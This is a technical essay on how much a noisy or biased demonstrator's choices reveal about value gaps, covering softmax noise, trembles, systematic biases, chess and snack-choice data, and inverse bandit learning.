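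When the demonstrator's noise is very low, it makes too few errors to estimate the gap. The required number of choices grows roughly as 100·exp(x)/x², where x is the gap relative to the noise, and more than doubles from x = 10 to x = 11. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore estimate gaps only from rounds in which both actions have at least a minimum probability.

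A single expected error can be enough at βΔ = 10. With about one error to count, the observer knows the error rate only to within a factor of about e, but this makes the log-ratio uncertain by only about 1, or 10% of its value.

The last two rows are too optimistic. The standard error formula assumes that estimates follow a normal distribution, and a common rule of thumb, which Yee cites, requires np(1 − p) to exceed 10. This product is about 17 in the third row, 4 in the fourth and 1 in the last. Meeting that threshold would take about 1,500 choices at βΔ = 5 and about 220,000 at βΔ = 10. With 22,028 choices at βΔ = 10, the observer has a 37% chance of seeing no errors.

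Between the extremes, the exact noise level matters less. If a demonstrator takes the better action between 75% and just under 99% of the time, estimating the value gap requires at most about twice as many choices as it does at 92%.

All these figures assume independent choices. Someone who answers the same question 228 times in a row will remember earlier answers and repeat them, so the record will contain less information than 228 independent answers would. Recorded sequences of behaviour have a related problem, because each state depends on the one before. Belomestny and colleagues prove bounds in which the number of recorded choices is divided by the mixing time, a measure of how long the starting state keeps affecting later ones.

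The frequency-weighted error measure that Belomestny and colleagues use doesn't reflect how hard it is to estimate large gaps. For a single decision between two actions, the weighted squared error is about 1/(β²n) whatever the size of the gap. By this measure, a less noisy demonstrator is always better, even when its errors are so rare that the observer can't tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 10. Their convergence rates for smooth values don't show the difficulty either, because the theorem assumes a limit on the gaps and includes the effect of that limit in an unspecified constant.

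### When the worse action never appears

If the demonstrator never takes B, the estimated log-ratio is infinite, but the data still put a lower limit, though no upper limit, on the scaled gap βΔ. If B has probability q, the chance of seeing none in n choices is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n. After 1,000 choices without a B, the observer can rule out values of q above 0.3% with 95% confidence. A q of 0.3% corresponds to a log-ratio of 5.8, so βΔ is probably at least that large.

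An observer who needs a single number can smooth the counts by adding 0.5 to each, a common remedy that Yee mentions. This works well at moderate noise levels. For 20 choices at βΔ = 2.4, the demonstrator makes no errors 18% of the time, but the smoothed estimates still average 2.36.

For larger gaps, smoothing biases the estimate downwards. At βΔ = 5, the smoothed estimates from 20 choices average about 3.6, so an observer comparing the two gaps would conclude that the larger is about 1.5 times the smaller, when it is more than twice as large. If the demonstrator makes no errors, the estimate depends only on the number of choices, so it isn't a measurement of the gap. It is 5.3 after 100 choices, 7.6 after 1,000 and 9.9 after 10,000.

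A lower limit on the estimated probabilities has a similar effect. Belomestny and colleagues need one for their guarantees because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as its argument approaches zero. With two actions and a lower limit of 0.001, the estimated log-ratio cannot exceed about 6.9. The limit must be below the demonstrator's smallest probability, 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), which shrinks exponentially as the gap grows.

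For small counts, the observer should also avoid the usual interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate. Suppose 1,000 choices contain one error. The log-ratio is 6.9 with a standard error of 1, so that interval runs from about 4.9 to 8.9. A likelihood-ratio interval, which includes every gap that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, runs from 5.4 to 9.8. It extends further upwards because one error is weak evidence against a very low error rate. Yee shows that the likelihood-ratio test is free of the Hauck–Donner effect in the standard two-group example, so a larger difference between the groups always counts as stronger evidence.

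### Fixing β with a known gap

Choice frequencies give only the product βΔ, so the observer needs another way to learn β. The simplest is to watch the same demonstrator choose between two options whose value gap the observer already knows, such as moves in a game with a fixed points score. Dividing the log-ratio of the choice frequencies for this pair by the known gap gives β. If the known gap is 1 point and the demonstrator takes the better option 92% of the time, β is about 2.4 per point. Dividing the log-ratio for any other pair by 2.4 then gives that pair's value gap in points.

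This works because known rewards and a known error level determine β. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models a "satisficing" person, who accepts an average reward within some margin ε of the best available. The most random behaviour that meets this standard, which adds no further assumptions about the person's choices, follows the softmax rule. A larger margin always means a smaller β, so each margin corresponds to one β. In the game, taking the worse option 8.3% of the time loses 0.083 points per choice on average, which again implies a β of about 2.4.

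Calibration also requires data. The gap is now a ratio of two log-ratios, and when both relative errors are small their squares add, so a 10% error in each log-ratio gives a 14% error in the gap. Reducing this to 10% takes twice as many choices for each pair. Even if both pairs are at the ideal noise level, the total is about 911 choices, compared with 228 when β is known.

The calibration pair must also produce errors. Almost nobody takes one euro when offered two, so this choice is useless for estimating β even though its gap is obvious. A harder comparison would produce errors, but the method assumes that β is the same for this comparison as for the choices the observer wants to interpret, and people may be more careful with one than with the other.

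Psychologists who measure perception face a similar decision. In tests of depth vision, the share of correct answers rises with the strength of the stimulus, and the steepness of that rise corresponds to β. Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* that researchers often assume the same steepness for everyone, because estimating it for each person takes many more trials. If the assumed value is wrong, the estimate of the weakest stimulus a person can detect may be biased. Methods that also estimate steepness need a wider range of difficulty. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* describes one such method, PSI, which includes stimuli that people nearly always get right and others they often get wrong.

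A wrong β rescales all of a person's inferred value gaps by the same factor, which matters mainly when the observer compares people. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that estimating β from the person, instead of assuming it, brings the inferred reward closer to what the person intended.

### One noise level does not suit every gap

The ideal β is 2.4/Δ, so it differs from gap to gap. A demonstrator whose noise is ideal for a gap of 1 makes an error about once in 15,000 choices when the gap is 4. By the formula, measuring the larger gap to within 10% would take about 16,000 choices, 70 times the minimum.

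The opposite mistake, a demonstrator who is too noisy, requires fewer extra choices. If the gap is a quarter of the size for which the noise is ideal, βΔ is 0.6 and the observer needs about 1,200 choices, a little over five times the minimum. An observer who knows the gaps only roughly should therefore prefer a demonstrator who is somewhat too noisy to one who is somewhat too precise.

Atkinson and Woods find the same asymmetry when both the constant and the slope are unknown. They calculate a design's efficiency when the experimenter has guessed the slope wrongly. If the true slope is four times the guess, the two doses are so extreme that almost no subject responds to the lower one and almost every subject responds to the higher one. Efficiency falls to 5.7%, so the experimenter needs about 17 times as many trials as with the right design. If the true slope is a quarter of the guess, efficiency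 is 41.5% and the experimenter needs only 2.4 times as many trials. As a general guide, Atkinson and Woods suggest keeping response probabilities between 15% and 85%.

One remedy for not knowing the slope in advance is to proceed in stages: start with a guess, run a few trials, then update the estimate and use it to choose the next trials. An observer of choices can rarely set β the way an experimenter sets a dose, but may be able to allow less time for each decision, pick more or less careful demonstrators, or change the options. If the demonstrator has chosen A over B in each of the first 30 choices, further choices between them will probably be wasted, and the observer should replace one of the options with something closer in value to the other.

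### Measuring a large gap in steps

Replacing options in this way also lets an observer measure gaps that are too large to measure directly. Suppose the gap between the best and worst of five options is βΔ = 10, and the other three divide it into four steps of 2.5. When choosing between the best and worst options, the demonstrator makes about one error in 22,000 choices. When choosing between neighbouring options, it picks the better one 92.4% of the time.

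Under the softmax rule, log-ratios add, so the four steps sum to the full gap of 10. Measuring each step to within 20%, a standard error of 0.5, is enough to measure the full gap to within 10%, because independent variances add and the sum has a standard error of √4 × 0.5 = 1. Each step takes 57 choices, so all four take about 230, compared with 22,000 for the direct comparison.

More generally, if K equal steps share n choices, the variance of their sum is K²/(np(1 − p)), where p now refers to neighbouring options. Setting the standard error to a tenth of the full gap x gives

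$$n = \frac{100}{(x/K)^2\,p(1-p)}$$

This is the earlier formula for a single gap of size x/K. With enough intermediate options, the observer can measure a gap of any size using only as many choices as it takes to measure one step to the same relative error. A step of 2.4 requires the fewest choices. Dividing the gap of 10 into ten steps of 1 would take 509 choices, more than twice as many as four steps need but still a small fraction of the 22,000 needed to measure the gap directly.

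With 57 choices per step, the observer expects only about four errors on each step and may well see just one or two on at least one of them. Applying the rule that np(1 − p) should exceed 10 raises the total to about 570 choices, compared with 220,000 for the direct comparison. The steps also needn't be equal. If an intermediate option is missing and leaves a step of 5, about 390 choices are enough by the standard error formula, as long as most of them are on the large step. Yee similarly advises sampling more heavily where one outcome is rare when comparing two groups.

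Research on paired comparisons helps with choosing the steps. The Bradley–Terry model is the softmax rule applied to two options at a time. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that a set of m options has m − 1 unknown values, since only differences matter, and that the best pairs to compare depend on those values. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) draws the options as points and each comparison as a line between two points, weighted by its share of the data. The five options above form a chain of four lines, the fewest that can connect them.

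If log-ratios do not add up, the sum of a chain's steps is wrong and nothing in the chain's data shows it. The observer can test this by adding a comparison that closes a loop, for example between the first option and the third, whose log-ratio should be 5. The test may fail because some pairs are easier to judge than others. Most people choosing between a dinner and the same dinner with a free coffee will take the coffee nearly every time, although it adds little value, so the step looks much larger than it is. On the other hand, comparing the two ends of the chain directly is far more affected by trembles, since even one slip in a thousand choices would far outnumber real errors that occur once in 22,000.

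The observer also needs options whose values fall between the best and the worst, and gambles can supply them. Three gambles that give a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of the best option, and the worst one otherwise, divide the gap into four equal steps if the demonstrator judges gambles by their average worth. An observer with a fixed record of choices can use only the intermediate comparisons already in that record.

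### Collecting data for order or for size

Noise is a disadvantage if the observer only wants to know which action is best. A single choice by an optimal demonstrator shows this, ties aside, whether there are two actions or fifty. A demonstrator who picks the best action 92% of the time picks a wrong one 8% of the time. Going by the majority of three choices reduces the risk of error to about 2%, and the majority of five reduces it to about 0.5%.

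Less noise always makes it easier to learn which of two actions the demonstrator prefers. To reduce the risk of getting the order wrong to about 2%, the observer needs around 420 choices at βΔ = 0.2, 17 at βΔ = 1 and three at βΔ = 2.4. At βΔ = 5, a single choice is wrong less than 1% of the time. A demonstrator at βΔ = 10 therefore reveals the order almost perfectly, but its choices provide almost no direct information about the size of the gap.

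To learn the order of preferences, the observer should therefore ask for careful choices by skilled people in as many situations as possible. Learning the size of preferences requires repeated choices between options close enough in value that people sometimes choose the worse one.

Suppose an observer can record 300 choices and wants to learn about 300 states with two actions each. If the demonstrator is optimal, the observer can identify the better action in every state from one choice per state, but can't measure any of the value gaps. If the demonstrator picks the better action 92% of the time in every state, one choice per state gives the observer the right answer in about 275 states, but the observer doesn't know which 25 are wrong. If the observer instead records all 300 of this demonstrator's choices in one state, it learns that state's gap to within about 9% and nothing about the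 other 299.

The conflict is less severe if the value gap in every state depends on the same few quantities, such as price, travel time and comfort, because each choice then carries information about all the gaps. The observer can estimate the weight of each quantity from 300 different choices without repeating any of them, much as a logistic regression estimates one slope from beetles tested at many doses.

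## Which kinds of error carry information

Most of the errors so far have followed the softmax rule. The exception was the epsilon-greedy demonstrator, whose choices showed which action was best but not by how much. An error reveals the size of a value gap only if its probability, or the kind of mistake, changes when the values change.

### Trembles

A tremble is an error whose probability doesn't depend on how bad its consequences are. Someone who presses the wrong one of two buttons 1% of the time, whatever the buttons do, is trembling.

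Fisher information shows this for any rule that links choices to values. If p is the probability of taking the better of two actions, and p′ is the rate at which p changes with the value gap Δ, then one choice carries

$$I(\Delta)=\frac{(p')^2}{p(1-p)}$$

For a softmax demonstrator, p′ is βp(1 − p), which gives the earlier formula, β²p(1 − p). For a demonstrator who only trembles, p′ is zero and so is the information. A learner who tries every action a fixed number of times before settling on one also makes uninformative errors during the trial period.

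People probably make both kinds of error. Suppose an otherwise softmax demonstrator picks at random on 2% of occasions. Even an observer who knows this rate loses information about the gap:

| βΔ | Error rate, softmax only | Error rate with trembles | Information that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 9.2% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

At the ideal noise level, trembles have little effect because most errors still depend on the gap. At βΔ = 10, nearly every error is a tremble. As the gap grows, the log-ratio of the true choice probabilities levels off at about 4.6, the natural log of 99.

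### Systematic errors

A biased demonstrator may make the same mistake every time, with no randomness. In the earlier choice, stopping pays 2 now, while continuing pays nothing now and y at the next step. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 continues if y is above 2.2. A short-sighted one, with a discount factor of 0.5, continues only if y is above 4.

If y is either 3 or 5, the patient demonstrator goes on in both cases, while the short-sighted one stops at 3 and goes on at 5. The short-sighted demonstrator's mistake at 3 therefore makes it more informative. But if y is either 1 or 3, the short-sighted demonstrator stops in both cases, and only the patient one, which stops at 1 and goes on at 3, lets the observer tell them apart. Short-sightedness changes the value of y at which the demonstrator switches from stopping to going on. This helps when the new switching point falls between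 the rewards that the observer needs to tell apart.

Each demonstrator still gives only an inequality. An observer who sees one go on and the other stop learns that y lies between 2.2 and 4. Rolland and colleagues can get exact rewards from two known discount factors only because their demonstrators also choose with softmax noise.

Optimism can also reveal the scale of the rewards. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, an optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω times its value), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose ω is 0.1 and the optimist can choose either 7 for certain or a fair coin flip for 10 or nothing. The optimist treats the chance of winning as 73%, so the flip seems worth 7.3 and the optimist takes it. If every reward is half as large, the chance of winning seems to be 62%, so the flip seems worth 3.1 and the optimist prefers the certain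 3.5.

A demonstrator with accurate beliefs takes the certain reward in both cases. More generally, an optimal demonstrator's choices never reveal whether all the rewards have doubled. The optimist's choices do reveal this, but only to an observer who knows ω.

### Reaching new states

An imperfect demonstrator also reaches states that an optimal one avoids. For example, a driver who misses a motorway exit has to choose between an illegal U-turn and a ten-mile detour, and that choice shows how they weigh time against risk.

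Suppose a demonstrator starts at a junction where the better action ends the journey and the worse one leads to a side road, where the demonstrator must choose between X and Y. An optimal demonstrator never enters the side road, so the observer learns nothing about X and Y. A softmax demonstrator with βΔ = 2.4 at the junction enters it on 8.3% of journeys, and on those journeys the observer sees which of X and Y it chooses.

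Trembles also let the observer learn the order of two actions that would otherwise never appear in the record. A demonstrator who picks at random on 10% of occasions, and otherwise chooses optimally, enters the side road about 50 times in a thousand. Once there, the demonstrator takes the better of X and Y 95% of the time. The observer can therefore tell which action is better, but not by how much, because trembles occur at the same rate whatever the size of the gap.

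Waiting for mistakes is a slow way to collect data. Measuring the gap between X and Y to within 10% takes at least 228 choices between them, which means about 2,700 journeys if the demonstrator enters the side road by mistake 8.3% of the time. If that road leads to a second side road, which the demonstrator also enters by mistake 8.3% of the time, only about seven journeys in a thousand reach the second one. An observer who can start the demonstrator on the side road avoids the wait. Knowing the gap matters most if the observer later has to act where the main route is closed.

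### Simulated biases

Chan and colleagues built their biased demonstrators by altering the Bellman equation, which defines how good a state is when the demonstrator acts optimally:

$$V(s)=\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

A computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess for every state's value, calculating the right-hand side to get new values, and repeating until the values stop changing. Each part of the equation can be changed to introduce a bias, and Chan and colleagues tried eight biases. The last column of the table follows from the formulas.

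| Bias | What changes | Can doubling every reward alter choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax noise | a softmax-weighted average replaces the maximum | yes |
| Illusion of control | probabilities of outcomes, raised to a power n | no |
| Optimism or pessimism | probabilities of outcomes, weighted by exp(ω × value) | yes |
| Prospect bias | rewards, compressed by a logarithm, with losses multiplied by c | yes |
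| Extremal bias | the best moment counts, rather than the sum of all moments | no |
| Lower discount factor | γ | no |
| Short planning horizon | only the next h steps count | no |
| Hyperbolic discounting | future value, divided by a term that grows with that value | yes |

Apart from the softmax demonstrator, they all take whichever action looks best to them.

The first test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Every action led to one of two states. Leaving any of three particular states earned a reward, and each reward had four possible sizes, which made 64 candidate combinations. The observer knew the bias and its strength exactly, watched trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps, and used Bayes' rule to update its probability for each candidate.

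Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it finally assigns to the true reward. The loss is zero if the observer is certain of the true reward, and about 4.16 if it considers all 64 candidates equally likely.

Given enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that beat the rational demonstrator, and the advantage grew with trajectory length. At 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and softmax with β = 10. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, were worse than rationality. Some biases can therefore help at a favourable strength, but these results give no reason to expect an arbitrary bias to help.

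The second-placed setting, n = 0.1, is named for the illusion of control, but it makes the demonstrator underestimate its control by treating the possible outcomes as almost equally likely. A large n produces the actual illusion, in which the demonstrator acts as if outcomes were certain. The success of the n = 0.1 setting also shows that a bias can help without revealing the scale of the rewards.

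These simulations provide little evidence about the benefit of reaching new states, because trajectories started in every state that had no reward. They mostly show the effect of behaviour that varies more with the reward.

A second test, on a grid of 25 squares, makes the reasons for this variation visible. The demonstrator crosses ice towards two squares with rewards between 0 and 4, and loses 10 if it falls into a hole. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. The results resembled those from the random problems, and Chan and colleagues give examples of how particular demonstrators differ from the rational one:

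- When the far reward is 4, a rational demonstrator detours around the hole towards it, whether the near reward is 0 or 1. A demonstrator that looks only five steps ahead goes for the near reward if it is 1.
- With rewards of 4 and 1 on either side of a hole, a rational demonstrator steps away from the hole whichever side the 4 is on. An optimist risks the fall and heads for the 4.
- A softmax demonstrator follows the rational route more closely when both rewards are 4 than when both are 1.

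### The short-sighted driver

In the third test, a simulated driver tries to move into the right-hand lane, between two slower cars, while keeping up speed. The four candidate rewards give speed a weight of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, takes the first step, and then plans again.

| Measure | Horizon of 3 | Horizon of 5 | Horizon of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
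| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of recovered reward | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Score when driving by it | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

An observer with no data has a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. The driver with a horizon of 7 merges between the two cars whatever the weight on speed, so the observer learns almost nothing. The drivers with shorter horizons also merge when the weight is low, but they leave the road to overtake the car in front when it is high enough.

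If two of the four weights made the driver overtake and two did not, the log loss would be log 2, or 0.693. If only one weight did, it would average three quarters of log 3, or 0.824. These are almost exactly the results for horizons of 3 and 5. The short-sighted driver's choices therefore seem to reveal which side of a threshold the weight is on, but almost nothing about where on that side it is. With a horizon of 3, the observer still couldn't tell a weight of 2 from a weight of 4.

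The last two rows come from a different method, which searches for the reward that best fits the behaviour. A similarity of 1 means the method recovered the relative weights perfectly, and a score of 1 means a car following the recovered reward drove as well as possible. Chan and colleagues started the search at the true weights, so a real observer should expect worse results. Even the badly wrong reward from the horizon of 7 gave a score of 0.856, because the car drove in the same situation the demonstrator had faced.

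### What the two propositions prove

Chan and colleagues also prove two propositions about the mutual information between the demonstrator's policy and the reward. If all the candidate rewards are equally likely, this mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates.

In their first proposition, Chan and colleagues show that in some problems a rational demonstrator reveals nothing about the reward parameter θ, while some irrational demonstrator that never chooses at random reveals it fully. In the proof, one action earns θ in every state and all others earn nothing, so a rational demonstrator always takes that action, whatever θ is. With two actions and ten states, there are 1,024 possible policies. If θ has 1,024 possible values, an irrational demonstrator could follow a different policy for each, and an observer who knew which policy went with which value could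 identify θ. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this irrationality is contrived, and the proposition gives no reason to think that human biases encode θ in this way.

The second proposition replaces the code with the softmax rule, and its proof works like the earlier example of the good place and the bad place. One action is worth θ, a whole number of at least 1, and the other is worth nothing. A rational agent always picks the first action, so its behaviour doesn't reveal θ, but the exact softmax probabilities do. There can be as many possible values of θ as we like, so softmax behaviour can be "arbitrarily" more informative.

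But the observer sees only N choices, and if the choices are independent, their order gives no information beyond the count of each action. That count has N + 1 possible values, from 0 to N, so it can carry at most log(N + 1) nats of information. A hundred choices carry at most 4.6 nats, however many candidates there are. Identifying θ with certainty among 1,000 equally likely candidates would take at least 999 choices, even if every count corresponded to a single candidate.

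In practice the observer learns much less than this. The standard error shrinks with the square root of N, so the number of distinguishable values grows roughly with the square root of N, and the information grows about half as fast as the limit. Large values of θ are also hard to tell apart. With β = 1 and 100 choices, the observer has a 91% chance of seeing no errors if θ is 7 and a 99.5% chance if θ is 10. The softmax demonstrator still reveals more about θ than the rational one, which reveals nothing about it in this problem, but its advantage is bounded when the record is limited.

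### Mistaking a bias for noise

All these gains depend on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the random problems and the driving task with an observer that assumed every demonstrator was softmax with β = 10. The damage from the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the biases, and in some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

In one example from the grid, a demonstrator that looks at most four steps ahead walks to the near reward because it cannot see the far one. A softmax demonstrator would do this only if the near reward were not much smaller than the far one, so the observer wrongly concludes that this is the case. More data of the same kind makes the observer more confident in this mistake. An observer who assumed a lower β would have drawn weaker conclusions, so part of the error may come from assuming β = 10, which allows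 for little noise.

Assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength often worked better than assuming the softmax model. So did confusing a low discount factor with a short horizon, which are both types of short-sightedness. These results are encouraging, but in general behaviour alone can only partly separate a bias from a reward.

Chan and colleagues simulated every demonstrator because they could not assign biases to real people or check an inferred reward against a person's true one. Their results show which errors would be informative if people made them. Human data is still needed to determine whether people's errors depend on how much reward they would lose by making them.

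### Choosing between snacks

In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, 31 hungry participants bid for individual snacks in an auction designed to make honest bids the best strategy. They then saw pairs of snacks and chose the one they wanted to eat or, in another condition, the one they wanted to avoid. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is the softmax rule for two options, to predict the choices from the difference between the bids.

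The slope of such a curve gives β. In *Item memorability has no influence on value-based decisions*, each unit of value difference multiplied the odds of choosing a food by 6.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.05 to 8.51. β is therefore about 1.9 per unit of value on that scale, the natural logarithm of 6.56. But the researchers note that their rule for excluding participants guaranteed a significant relationship, so the estimate describes those who remained and is not evidence that people in general choose this way.

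The softmax rule requires the error rate to depend only on the value gap, and the data in *Value-based decision making via sequential sampling with hierarchical competition and attentional modulation* suggest that it mostly does. Accuracy rose steeply with the difference between the two values (a coefficient of 3.278) and slightly with their sum (0.239). These coefficients imply that making both options better by the same amount, which leaves the gap unchanged, raises accuracy as much as widening the gap by 15% of that amount. An observer using log-ratios would therefore slightly overestimate the gaps between good options compared with those between poor ones.

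Any study of this type has trouble measuring how much value a person loses by making a mistake. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalyses an experiment in which 30 participants said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from $0 to $3, and then chose between pairs. Because each snack appeared several times, the researchers could track preferences through the session, and they found that the values changed. Some choices that look like errors when judged by the original ratings may have been correct by the time people made them.

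Noisy ratings can even create the pattern that researchers are looking for. Suppose people always choose the snack they want more, but their bids miss its true value by up to 50 cents. The higher of two bids may well belong to the less wanted snack if the bids differ by 20 cents, but not if they differ by two dollars. Apparent errors would therefore become rarer as the gap between bids grew, even though nobody had chosen wrongly. Food choices are consistent with value-dependent errors, but the evidence is weaker than the steep curves suggest.

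### Chess moves graded by computer

This problem doesn't arise in chess, because the players' goal is known and a computer program can evaluate a move without asking the player. Chess programs measure a player's advantage in pawns, so the size of an error is how many pawns worse the move is than the best one.

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) analysed games between players of nearly equal strength, grouped by Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. Most groups had between 5,000 and 25,000 moves. A chess program considered up to 50 alternatives in each position. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, chose the program's first choice 56.3% of the time, and players rated 1600 chose it 42.9% of the time. The average loss per move, on a scale that compresses large losses, was 0.056 for players rated 2700 and 0.137 for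 players rated 1600.

Regan and Haworth gave each chess move a score of exp(−(δ/s)^c), where δ is the gap in value between that move and the best one, s measures how poorly the player distinguishes moves, and c sets how fast the score falls as the gap grows. If c = 1 and choice probabilities are proportional to the scores, this is the softmax rule with β = 1/s. The fitted values of c were between 0.43 and 0.545, close to a square root, so quadrupling the gap only about doubled (δ/s)^c. They also replaced the proportional rule with another formula because it fitted better.

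*London Calling* (2018), a blog post about a model of the same type, tests the softmax rule directly on 10,289 moves from the London tournament of 1883. The players chose the best move 47.3% of the time. With its noise level set to reproduce this figure, the model predicted an average loss of 0.145 pawns per move, but the true average was 0.270. It also predicted that players would choose the second-best move 13.8% of the time, but they chose it 16.9%.

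The players did make costlier errors less often:

| Loss of at least | Share of moves | β per pawn implied by the fall to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pawns | 6.56% | 1.6 |
| 1 pawn | 2.92% | 1.0 |
| 2 pawns | 1.11% | 0.6 |
| 4 pawns | 0.34% | |

If moves at every level of loss were equally available, a softmax demonstrator would produce the same β in every row. The fall in β down the last column means that large errors are more common than we would expect from the small ones. An observer who calibrated β on the first row would estimate the two-pawn difference between the last two rows at about 0.7 pawns. This calculation is rough, because positions differ in how many moves they offer at each level of loss.

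Part of the mismatch may come from measuring losses in pawns. Losing a pawn can halve a player's chances in an even game but hardly matter in a lost one. When *London Calling* measures losses by expected score instead, the same softmax model falls short by 13% rather than 46%. Pooling players may also contribute, since a mixture of careful and careless softmax players makes more large errors than a single player of average care. But pooling can't be the whole explanation, because Regan and Haworth separated players by strength and still rejected the simple rule.

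Changing the scale of costs does not fix the softmax rule either. With an extra exponent like c, the model in *London Calling* matched both the best-move rate and the average loss, but its predicted rate for the second-best move fell to 10.9%. A model that takes the logarithm of the probabilities twice came much closer to the observed rate, at 17.4%, but it still predicted about twice as many four-pawn errors as the players made.

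Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, assumes the softmax rule for the choice between the best and second-best moves, calling it natural, and estimates that 1/β is about a tenth of a pawn for experts and one pawn for beginners. With the expert value, a player choosing between two moves a full pawn apart would pick the worse one about once in 22,000 times. The London data suggest that extrapolating from small gaps to large ones in this way greatly underestimates how often players make big mistakes.

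### Cost and difficulty

A mistake can be rare because it would lose a lot or because it is easy to avoid. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied chess positions with at most six pieces, for which a database gives the result of perfect play. They defined a blunder as any move that makes this result worse for the player, and examined 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 from top-level tournaments.

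Amateurs were about 15 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and top players about 100 times. These ratios come from a model that treats all blunders alike, whether they turn a win into a draw or into a loss. The ratios therefore show that players avoid blunders, but not whether players avoid worse ones more.

The study also found a large effect of difficulty. Players rated 1200 blundered less often in positions where 30% of the legal moves were blunders than players rated 2700 did in positions where 90% were. A softmax rule can account for this because it predicts more blunders when more are available. It has more trouble explaining why, in some positions that occurred thousands of times, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, even though the mistake was equally bad for everyone. If β measures skill, stronger players have a higher β and should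 always make a given error less often.

An observer of chess players could probably use error rates to rank value gaps by size across positions of similar difficulty. Estimates of how much larger one gap is than another would be unreliable, and comparing an easy position with a hard one could get even the ranking wrong.

### Testing a record of choices

Which errors carry information differs between people and tasks, so an observer should test the data before inferring value gaps from it. The first test is whether errors that lose more value are rarer. It requires a measure of lost value that doesn't come from the choices, such as bids, a chess program's evaluations or known payments. The observer groups decisions by how much value an error would lose, keeping the number of options and the difficulty as similar as possible, and compares the error rates.

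Suppose the error rate is 20% in 200 decisions with small value gaps and 10% in 200 decisions with large ones. The difference of ten percentage points has a standard error of 3.5, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the error rate stays flat as the gap grows, the errors are trembles. If it falls and then levels off, the demonstrator probably makes both trembles and errors that depend on the gap, and the level where the rate settles indicates how common the trembles are. When the gaps are estimated from ratings, the observer should collect several ratings for each item. If averaging them makes most of the errors at small gaps disappear, the noise was in the ratings.

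The second test is the earlier check that log-ratios add up around a loop of options, and it needs no outside measure of cost. The observer offers A against B, B against C, and A against C, as three separate choices. Suppose the demonstrator prefers A to B 84.1% of the time and B to C equally often, so that each log-ratio is 1.67. The third pair then distinguishes between noise models:

| Noise | A over C | Log-ratio for A and C | Sum of the two steps |
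|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 96.6% | 3.34 | 3.34 |
| Normally distributed | 97.7% | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Trembles only | 84.1% | 1.67 | 3.34 |

With 75 choices for each pair, the result for pure trembles would typically be three standard errors away from the sum. Telling normally distributed noise from softmax noise takes far more data, because the difference reaches two standard errors only with about 1,300 choices for each pair. Confusing those two therefore does little harm at gaps of this size.

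Testing whether the log-ratios add up requires choices from separate pairs. If the demonstrator chooses from A, B and C together, the log-ratios of A to B and B to C always sum to that of A to C, whatever the noise, because the frequency of B cancels. The observer can still use such data for a related test, by comparing the log-ratio of A to B with and without C on offer. Under the softmax rule, the two are equal.

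When the log-ratios add up, a single number for each option explains the choices, but that number may not measure what the demonstrator cares about. If bright packaging raises a snack's appeal by a fixed amount in every comparison, the log-ratios still add up. They also add up for a short-sighted demonstrator with softmax noise, though the recovered values leave out most future rewards. An outside measure of the value gap can expose such a bias only if it isn't affected by the same bias, and bright packaging may raise people's bids as well as influence their choices.

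## Learners and demonstrators of mixed skill

The softmax demonstrator knows the value of every action and still sometimes picks a worse one. People also choose badly because they don't yet know which option is best, or because they never learned part of the task. Such mistakes need not follow a fixed error curve. An observer can still use them if it knows how the demonstrator learns, or how much the demonstrator loses through its choices.

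### Watching someone learn

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose payoffs vary by chance, like a row of slot machines. The learner doesn't know the average payoffs and has to discover them by trying the options. Each time it tries a worse option, it loses, on average, the value gap between that option and the best one. Regret is the total of these losses, so an option with gap Δ tried n times adds nΔ to it.

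Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) study the "inverse bandit" problem in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. An observer sees which option a learner picks in each round, but not the payoffs, and must estimate from this single record how much worse each option is than the best. Stuart Russell had asked in 1998 whether an observer could find the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

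A learner needs only a few tries to reject a terrible option, but many to reject one that is almost as good as the best. When it gives up on an option therefore depends on the size of the value gap between that option and the best one.

The clearest case is successive elimination. The learner tries every remaining option once, then every remaining option again, and so on. It keeps an average payoff for each option, along with a margin of error that shrinks as the tries add up. It drops an option for good once that option's average trails the leader's by two margins. In the standard version, the margin after n tries is √(2 log T/n), where T is the total number of rounds. When the learner drops an option, the gap it has observed is about two margins, so the observer can estimate

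$$\hat\Delta = 2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

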